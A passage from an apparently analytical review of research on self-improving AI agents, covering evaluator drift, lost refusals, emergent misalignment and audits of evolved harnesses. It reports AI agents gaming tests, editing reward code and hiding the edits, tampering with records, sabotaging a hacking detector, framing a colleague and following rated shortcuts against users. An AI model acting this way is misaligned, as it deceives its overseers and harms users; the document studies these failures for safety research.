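| DeepSWE (large coding tasks) | tasks solved, out of 28 | 21 | 23 |
| Polyglot (coding exercises) | tasks solved, out of 166 | 116 | 119 |
| Writing papers | share accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing olympiad proofs | average grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The leads in programming are two and three tasks, too few to rule out luck. The best paper writer and the best prover also came from longer searches. At a cost closer to that of the fixed-evaluator search, the paper figure was 38.8%, still a large improvement, but the proof figure was 3.73, the same as with fixed evaluators.

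Better evaluation probably does not explain the lead on DeepSWE either. In that run, an evolved code reviewer judged the agents' work alongside the usual tests. The system replaced its reviewer 11 times, and every reviewer before the last approved more than 80% of the code that failed the tests. The last reviewer was better, but on code that earlier reviewers had also judged, it still approved 19% of the failing work and only 47% of the passing work. The winning agent appeared after only three replacements. Its advantage may have come from edits to code that the agents and reviewers shared. Such edits made up 83% of the accepted code changes in the run.

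Paper writing shows the biggest gain but has the least trustworthy measure. All four reviewers were AI systems, and one accepted 5% of the best writer's papers while another accepted 86%. One of the four also came from the evolving system, although without it the acceptance rates would still be about 26% and 44%. Higher acceptance could mean that the papers were better, or only that they were closer to what AI reviewers accept.

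The clearest sign of hacking comes from a side experiment in which Iacob and colleagues used a smaller model and kept the reviewer fixed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It correctly judged only 78% of the human papers in the anchor, half of which were rejects. In the runs that replaced the reviewer, accuracy on the anchor was above 90%, but the reviewers still accepted about 90% of their own writers' papers. These figures are not directly comparable because each run used its own reviewer, but replacing the reviewer clearly did not make it hard for papers to be accepted.

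### When the anchor is flawed

In this design, everything else depends on the anchor. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased, and that the human decisions and grades they used are imperfect.

Systematic labeling errors in the anchor do more harm than random ones. If ten of the anchor's 100 papers are mislabeled at random, no evaluator can learn the errors, so all evaluators lose about equally and the best one usually still wins. But if human reviewers wrongly accepted all ten because of impressive-looking statistics, an evaluator that is misled by the same statistics scores 100%, while one that judges every paper correctly scores 90%. The search then promotes the biased evaluator, and writers can win acceptance by adding impressive-looking statistics.

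An anchor with correct labels can also leave out cases that matter. The most accurate paper reviewer in the study came from the search with fixed evaluators. It agreed with 88% of human decisions, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The anchor contained only human-written papers, so a reviewer's score on it didn't measure this leniency.

Iacob and colleagues responded by adding a pool of AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarding the next reviewer for rejecting them:

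score = ½ · (good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ · (bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ · (pool papers rejected)

All three quantities are shares between 0 and 1. A reviewer that correctly judges 88% of both good and bad anchor papers but accepts the whole pool scores 0.66, while one that correctly judges 80% and rejects the whole pool scores 0.85. As expected from this scoring, the search found a stricter reviewer. It accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones, and agreed with human decisions 80% of the time.

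This removed the leniency, but the pool is also biased, because every paper in it counts as bad even if the previous reviewer was right to accept some. A reviewer could also get the credit by recognising machine-written prose, without getting any better at judging science. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked.

### When hacking rose and when it fell

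Selection on hidden data was associated with less hacking in AIDE², while selection on visible tests picked the fake compiler in SpecBench. The simplest explanation is that hiding the score reduced hacking, though the experiments don't prove this because they used different tasks and measures. This explanation also fits the finding that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents hacked more often when they could see the checking code.

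More search did not close the typical gap in SpecBench, and with two of the three search methods the gap grew late in the run. With the third method, which repeatedly refines one program and keeps the version with the best visible score, the gap changed less during the run. But when the agent was OpenAI's Codex, this method produced the largest gap of the three. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

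Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When the visible tests for the database also covered combinations of features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy additional tests that required conflicting changes to tightly connected code. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero. Replacing evaluators helped where a trustworthy anchor covered the kind of work agents were producing.

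The fake compiler affected one task, but a hack that an agent writes into its own harness passes to later versions. Wang and colleagues warn that such failures can compound across versions. Hacking fell after self-modification in AIDE², the only system here measured both before and after. Rerunning AIDE² with public scores as the grade, and everything else the same, would show how much of that drop depended on keeping the grade private.

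## Experiments: whether self-improvement erodes safety or shifts goals

Besides reward hacking, a self-improving agent could become dangerous by no longer refusing harmful requests or by coming to pursue a different goal. A changed goal would affect its behaviour even where there is no score to exploit. These changes are easy to confuse. An agent that no longer refuses may be obeying a malicious user rather than pursuing a new goal, and one that games its tests may behave well elsewhere.

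### Four routes to a less safe agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that improve by changing their model's weights, their memory, their tools, or their workflow, which is the sequence of model calls that produces an answer.

To study changes in weights, Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All the models trained this way became less safe on standard sets of harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they ran the training for 200 steps and tested every ten, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites at first, but did neither after self-training. SEAgent clearly lost refusals it once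 had, but that description fits some of the Absolute-Zero models less well, because they started as base models, which have had little or no training to refuse.

In the memory experiment, the weights stayed frozen while a coding agent called SE-Agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and stored summaries of its strategies. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without these summaries. Without the summaries, it refused 159 requests and fulfilled 1; with them, it refused 87 and fulfilled 33. It neither refused nor fulfilled the other 40, so the increase in harm was smaller than the drop in refusals.

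The workflow experiment also used frozen weights. A search ran for 20 rounds to find a workflow that solved more programming exercises. The best workflow only asks the model for three separate answers and then picks one. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the three attempts are independent, the model refuses each with probability 0.363, and the workflow refuses only if the model refuses all three times. The workflow would then refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of requests. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. Still, refusals can almost disappear even if the model is no more willing to help than before.

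The tool experiments, unlike the others, have no measurements from before self-improvement to compare with. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it where a security weakness would matter. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% to 76%. Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. Agents that write and accept insecure code are a problem for self-improvement, but these results don't show that self-improvement made the agents less safe.

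Simple warnings helped in every case where Shao and colleagues tried them. Telling agents to check outside projects for safety raised the refusal rate of two models to about 69%. They also told the agent to treat the notes in its memory as references and decide independently, and added a reminder to pay attention to safety to the workflow's final step.

| Response to requests for malicious code | Before | After self-improvement | After, with a warning |
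|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

None of these warnings restored the original level of safety. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again before reuse, but they did not test this.

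### Memories of harmless work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at memory in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents, whose weights stayed frozen, stored notes from harmless web or household tasks and then faced harmful ones. With a fixed set of notes, the share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, across seven models and three benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points.

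Longer prompts can make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone caused the change by replacing the notes with extra instructions of about the same length. The table shows results on 100 harmful browser tasks for agents that updated their notes as they worked.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out without notes | With notes | With longer instructions instead |
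|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone therefore made little difference. The control isn't perfect, because GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions and included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. Notes on an irrelevant subject would have been a better substitute.

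Human annotators then read the cases in which notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the notes explained how to complete tasks, such as by finding an object before using it, but not when to stop. In a minority, the notes mainly fixed formatting errors that had kept the agent from completing the task, so the agent had seemed safe only because it was failing, not because it was refusing. These made up 0–17% of the cases on the browser tasks, depending on the model, and 18–39% on the household tasks.

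Giving agents more notes at once made them less safe. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents carried out fewer harmful tasks but also fewer harmless ones.

The two teams agree that memories of harmless work can weaken refusals without any change to the weights, and suspect that such memories push agents towards finishing the task. They differ on the size of the effect. Shao and colleagues' 45-point drop comes from one agent on one benchmark. Zhao and colleagues tested more models and controlled for length, so their smaller figures are probably more typical. In their longest run, of more than 800 steps, the share of unsafe behaviour rose only from about 52% to just over 55%.

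These experiments are good evidence that agents can stop refusing harmful requests, but not that their goals have changed, because an agent that carries out a harmful request is still doing what its user asked.

### Learning to chase ratings

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents a memory of which past actions had earned high ratings. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a shortcut that had worked well before but would be wrong now. One medical agent, whose memory showed high ratings for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Telling the agents to treat memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

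Because people wrote these memories, the figure measures how easily a bad lesson misleads an agent, not how often agents learn one. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent learned a bad lesson by itself. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. Soon afterwards, its rate of unsafe responses jumped. This result comes from one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows only that an agent can learn a bad lesson this way.

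In this experiment, the agents developed a habit of exploiting scores while their weights stayed frozen. Shao and colleagues did not test whether that habit affected how the agents handled unrelated tasks.

### From flattery to tampering

Research on whether such habits spread has mostly used gradient training, which adjusts a model's weights. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that were easy to game. The earliest rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then tested the models on a task that was not part of this training, in which the models could edit the code that calculated their own reward.

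A model trained on the whole series edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. This is evidence that a model that learns to exploit scores in mild ways can go on to exploit them in serious ways. But the rate was very low, and the new behaviour still raised a score, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a new goal.

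### Anthropic's production training

In 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested for wider changes in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about a few ways to cheat on coding tests, either through its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process, where these exploits worked.

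The model learned to cheat on coding tasks, and it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to passing them. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of trials. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

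Telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced its wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though it still cheated in over 99% of cases. This result suggests that the wider misalignment depends on how the model interprets the cheating, as well as on the cheating itself. In the text that models learn from, people who cheat often do other bad things, so a model rewarded for forbidden cheating may take on more of that character than a model that is following instructions when it cheats.

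### Attempts to replicate the result

Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so other researchers had to build substitutes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When prompts described the exploits, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. The worst of these runs averaged 6.4% misalignment over six tests, and the largest model hardly changed.

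When documents taught the exploits instead, one run averaged 12.8%. Nearly 11 of those percentage points came from a single test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time to expand its own role. The documents also raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so learning to cheat can't explain the whole increase.

Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. This is only weak evidence against the technique, because they tested it on one small model, with one run per prompt, and under a setting they later suspected of limiting misalignment.

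In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) got results closer to Anthropic's with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so cheating was the way to pass. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, including willingness to deceive users and to frame a colleague. With five runs per condition, runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while inoculated runs scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat.

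The researchers then tried to get the same protection without changing the training prompt, by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run without the documents. A model's stated views on cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change it.

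A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. As intended, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often on ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Neither the documents nor the cheating alone had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but may fail to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

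### Misalignment that appears only on cue

A model that passes ordinary safety tests after inoculation may still be misaligned in some situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad examples, such as insecure code, and tested them with and without reminders of that training. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to format them as Python code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the problem.

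Models trained with inoculation prompting could similarly behave badly when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. These experiments trained models to imitate examples instead of rewarding them for passing tests, so they may exaggerate the problem for reinforcement learning. They still show that good behaviour on standard questions does not rule out bad behaviour on other prompts.

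### How far this amounts to a changed goal

The Anthropic study is the best evidence here for a changed goal, because the model worked against its developers in settings where cheating on a test would not have helped it. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* has no comparable result. Jose and Stastny support the claim that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour, and Golechha and colleagues support it for some models and tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalizable, which is too strong a description given how much the results vary between models.

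A stable goal should also lead to similar choices in different situations, but much of this misbehaviour depends on the test, the wording of the training prompt or even the format of the answer. In many cases, it may be more accurate to say that the model learned to play a bad character in certain contexts. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies reward hacking in small reasoning tasks, similarly distinguishes hacking, which it treats as a product of flawed incentives, from scheming, which requires deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal.

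The theorems on goal preservation don't rule out such changes, because here an outside training process changed the weights, not the agent itself.

### From trained weights to evolved harnesses

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests why gradient training can have such wide effects. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow training task, but general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. This explanation depends on changing the weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that finds an exploit can save it in its code or notes, but the underlying model stays the same. Results from gradient training are therefore weak evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents would develop new goals.

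Results on lost refusals carry over much better, since both teams observed the losses with frozen weights. Such losses are also easier to reverse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes changes to the harness as faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights. Deleting a bad memory removes its influence, provided someone finds it before it has shaped other parts of the harness or passed to descendants.

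Frozen weights do not rule out wider changes in behaviour either, because a model's behaviour also depends on what it reads. A harness full of notes about successful cheating might prompt the model to act like a cheat in other work, though none of these studies tested this. Researchers could take an agent whose harness had evolved to exploit scores, give it the misalignment tests that Anthropic used, and compare its results with those of the same model in its original harness. AIDE² would be a poor source of such agents, since its reward hacking fell.

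The distinction also matters less for systems such as ThetaEvolve, which train their language model during the search. If the evaluator had an exploitable bug, the model would learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, much as the models in the Anthropic study did.

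## Audits: what recorded self-improvement runs contain

Several teams have published the code and scores of every version their self-improving systems produced, so an auditor can read each edit and look for tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao did this for five systems. In one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), they report tampering in 63.1% of iterations, although the DGM's developers found no evidence of harmful behaviour in its agents. Much of this disagreement comes from how the audit defines tampering and how reliable its auditor is.

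### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

The audit's definition covers more than altering an evaluator, its inputs or its records. It describes each finding along two axes. One is the stage of the self-improvement loop in which the edit acts. The stages are execution, which runs an agent; evaluation, which turns the agent's output into a score; selection, which decides which agents to keep; recording, which saves versions and results; and propagation, which passes agents, memories and other context to later iterations.

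The other axis is the obligation that the edit breaks. The table lists the seven obligations, with invented examples.

| Obligation | What should hold | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | a score measures what it claims to measure | grading essays by their length |
| Representational fidelity | a record matches what happened | saving an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
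| Procedural integrity | a step follows the required procedure | skipping the second of two required test runs |
| Authorization and access | the agent stays within its permissions | reading the hidden answers |
| Protected artifacts | protected files keep their contents | changing a reference output |
| Provenance | each result belongs to the right version | logging a parent's score under its child's name |
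| Completeness | nothing required is missing | dropping failed tasks before averaging |

Auditors must be able to assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the change. Neither label requires intent or a higher score. Wang, Zhang and Shao introduce tampering as a way to raise measured performance without real improvement, but their labels also cover ordinary bugs. For example, a cleanup routine that deletes logs a later iteration needs may break the completeness obligation, even though the deletion probably makes the agent worse.

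The audit sensibly leaves out intent, because intent is hard to infer from code and a false record causes trouble whatever the reason for it. Its figures therefore don't measure the rate of cheating.

### Testing the auditors on planted edits

Real edits don't come with verified labels, so Wang, Zhang and Shao built a test with known answers. They took recorded changes from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, and had a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. Each pair had one tampering edit and one harmless edit, written for the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. Including harmless edits meant that an auditor couldn't score well just by recognising Sol's style.

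The auditors had to find the tampering edits within the full change. The table shows results for five of them.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this job | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

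The trained Qwen model found nearly as much tampering as the best auditors did, but it also flagged four in five harmless edits. For the real runs, Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna, which performed reasonably well at about a thirtieth of Sol's cost.

### What Luna found in the real runs

The audit covered the main published runs of four self-improving systems. It also covered ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its working files but does not evolve its own harness. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new agents, and its records do not show which agent descends from which.

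| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | – |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |

The last column gives averages over several runs. In Hyperagents and the DGM, the final best agent, after 80 to 100 iterations, still contained some findings from the first ten.

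Some of this tampering is certainly real. Wang, Zhang and Shao identified examples by hand in recorded runs and modeled the planted edits on them. It is much less certain how common the tampering is.

### How many findings could be false alarms

A single iteration often changes many things at once, and each harmless edit gives Luna another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose an iteration contains ten harmless edits and Luna flags each with an independent probability of 6.3%. The chance of at least one false alarm is

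1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

So Luna would flag about 48% of such iterations even if they contained no tampering. The figure would be 62% with 15 harmless edits and 73% with 20. These are close to the reported rates for the DGM and Hyperagents.

The share of Luna's findings that are correct also depends on how common tampering is. If 50 edits in 1,000 were tampering, Luna would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 60 of the other 950, so most of its findings would be wrong. If 200 in 1,000 were tampering, three-quarters of its findings would be correct.

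The 6.3% may overstate the problem, because the harmless planted edits were designed to resemble tampering. Most edits in a real run are probably easier to clear. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so some real cases presumably escaped it. It may miss more in real runs if natural tampering is subtler than Sol's.

The ADAS findings are also spread too evenly to fit randomly scattered false alarms. With an average of 1.12 findings per iteration, random scatter would leave about a third of iterations with none, but only 15% had none. Something in ADAS seems to trigger a finding in most iterations. It could be a recurring fault, or a harmless pattern that Luna keeps flagging by mistake.

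Wang, Zhang and Shao checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but they put the details in a supplement. Running Luna on harness changes written by human engineers would be a useful comparison. If it flagged half of those as well, the figures for the self-improving systems would be much less worrying.

### What the best agents inherited

The same arithmetic applies to the final agents. A lineage with 83 harmless edits would have about 5.2 false findings, the average for Hyperagents. About 56 harmless edits would produce the DGM's 3.5. Longer lineages accumulate more findings, both true and false, which may be why AFlow, with runs of at most 20 iterations, has so few.

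Early flagged edits would persist even without any special advantage, because descendants inherit any code that isn't removed. To show that selection favoured tampering, researchers would have to compare how often flagged and unflagged edits survived. Persistence is still a practical problem when a flag is correct, because dozens of later versions may depend on an early false record by the time anyone notices it.

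Luna's labels are less reliable than its detections. In the planted test, it both found an edit and named the right stage only 40.2% of the time, and both found an edit and named the right obligation 46.0% of the time, so the breakdown by stage is only a rough guide. Luna assigned 59% of the findings in Hyperagents to the evaluation stage. Recording was prominent in the DGM, at 30% of findings.

Zhang and colleagues kept the official evaluation procedure fixed in the main Hyperagents experiments, so the figure for Hyperagents doesn't mean that agents rewrote their own scores. The agents could edit other code that made judgements, such as their tools for tracking progress, and one of their tasks was to judge papers. Findings in such code might matter, but they don't show that an agent raised its official score. The best agents also improved on held-out tasks, so tampering can't account for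 the whole gain.

### Evolved harnesses against repeated attempts

Even a gain made without cheating can be weak evidence of a better harness, because each round of a search gives the system another try at the same tasks, and more tries alone will solve more of them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared harness evolution with simpler methods on the same budget. They ran every method for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. All the methods began with the same minimal harness, whose only tool ran commands.

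The table gives averages over three models. In the middle column, the agents couldn't see test results and had to settle on an answer themselves. In the last column, the methods could use test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Use of the budget | Tasks solved without tests | Tasks solved in any of five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
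| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the answer repeatedly | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Adapting the harness to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared harness came last among the four ways to use the larger budget. With tests, the best evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt, only about two points more than the initial harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare that 69.7% with the 82.0% for independent attempts, but this overstates the difference, because the 82.0% comes from using the tests to pick the best of five attempts. The fairer comparison is 79.0% against 82.0%.

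Unlike repeated attempts, an evolved harness can be reused on new tasks without repeating the search. To test this, the researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used ten others to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harnesses had overfitted to the tasks used in the search. That is plausible, but 34 tasks with two runs each could easily be too few to detect a real gain of a few points. The search was also short, with five rounds compared with the DGM's 80 iterations. The initial harness may already have been good enough, since a command line is all an agent needs for most tasks these models can solve.

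The result was different in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover, and it scores agents on how efficiently they finish compared with people. On its 25 public games, letting the agent rewrite its harness as it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames. On five longer games from another benchmark, the average gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

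In the game experiments, each harness adapted to a single game, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted the best score reached during the run. The gains are therefore good evidence that rewriting a harness can help with an unfamiliar problem, but not that the new harness would help with other problems.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports broader gains, with its final harnesses improving on both the search tasks and a held-out set in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest improvement was on AppWorld, where the model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%. But the system decided which edits to keep by checking results on both sets, so the held-out set influenced the selection. A third set not used in the search would give a cleaner estimate.

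Given these results, extra attempts probably account for part of the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, because its later agents tried each task several times and chose the best attempt. The fixed budget in AIDE² avoids much of this problem.

### Which models write and use good updates

A harness can also improve because a better model writes the updates or because the model using them follows them well. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by pairing different models in the two roles, using seven models and three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The updates could change skills (written procedures that an agent can load) and, on one benchmark, also prompts and memories. Each task was new to the harness when it was scored, so the updates could not simply store its answer.

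Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst models differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, had the highest gain on one benchmark, at 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, the two models wrote almost the same procedure.

The model that used the updates mattered much more. The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with the gain from the best of three update writers.

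| Model solving the tasks | Tasks solved before updates | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Taking the best of three noisy results exaggerates the gains somewhat, which matters most for the small ones. But the large gains for mid-strength models are hard to dismiss. Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had little room to improve, while the weakest often failed to use the help available. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts. When it did, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6.

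This pattern fits the DGM's large gain, since its starting agent also solved about 20% of the tasks. It also gives some reason to doubt that harness improvements will compound. If a much stronger model writes only slightly better updates, an agent that gets stronger may not get much better at improving its harness. But these updates were mostly short written procedures. Rewriting a whole search algorithm, as AIDE² does, may depend more on the model's ability.

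### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

The gains on SWE-bench Verified also depend on the quality of its tests. Zhang and colleagues used this set of 500 problems to select the DGM's agents because they understood that every problem was solvable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many cannot be solved from the information given.

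OpenAI, which had created the set in 2024, audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution need not have. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
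- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't ask for. In one case the original programmers had fixed three faults at once. The description covered one, but the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it can't be extended to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If none of those could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6, which started at 74.2%, would then have had about nine points to gain instead of 26, so its gain of 2.6 points looks a little less disappointing.

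Models solve some of these problems partly because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set. All three, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

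When such a benchmark supplies the selection score, a search can favour agents that guess an expected function name or prompt the model to recall the original fix, neither of which makes them better programmers. But memorization alone can't explain the DGM's gain, because its first and last agents used the same frozen language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also did much better than the first agent on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues thought was less likely to be in the model's training data.

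The research organisation Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks has also risen, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for similar flaws. Developers of self-improving agents may therefore have to replace or repair their selection tasks regularly.

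### Why the audit and AIDE² point in different directions

The audit found problems accumulating in the DGM and Hyperagents, while reward hacking in AIDE² fell from 55% to 32%. The way the systems select agents may partly explain the difference. AIDE² selects on private scores, while the DGM shows the benchmark's hidden tests to the model that proposes improvements. Hyperagents lets the agent that makes changes see earlier evaluation results, although it often selects on a separate validation set.

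The two studies also measured different things. Luna looked for broken obligations in edits to the harness. Srikanth and colleagues tested what finished agents did on new tasks, using a method from Zhao and colleagues that checks whether a faster kernel still helps in a real program. An agent with five faulty edits in its records might still write kernels that are faster in real programs, while one with no faulty edits might write kernels that are fast only in the test, because the language model inside it takes that shortcut.

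The two measures could classify the same edit differently. Srikanth and colleagues count the AIDE² agent's patch to a faulty scoring script as a repair, but an auditor who saw only the code might flag the agent for changing how its own work is scored.

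## Observation: self-improvement inside AI laboratories

The agents in these audits are research prototypes, and the language models inside them were not retrained. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the clearest signs should come from the companies that train the models. Those companies have the best data and choose what to publish, so it matters who measured each figure.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's own systems

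Google uses AlphaEvolve to improve the software and chips that train its Gemini models, and Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's candidate programs. The original AlphaEvolve paper of 2025 reported three gains of this kind:

- In data centres, an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. These would otherwise sit idle, for example because a machine has free processors but no free memory.
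- In chip design, AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit for the TPU, Google's own AI chip.
- In training, a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

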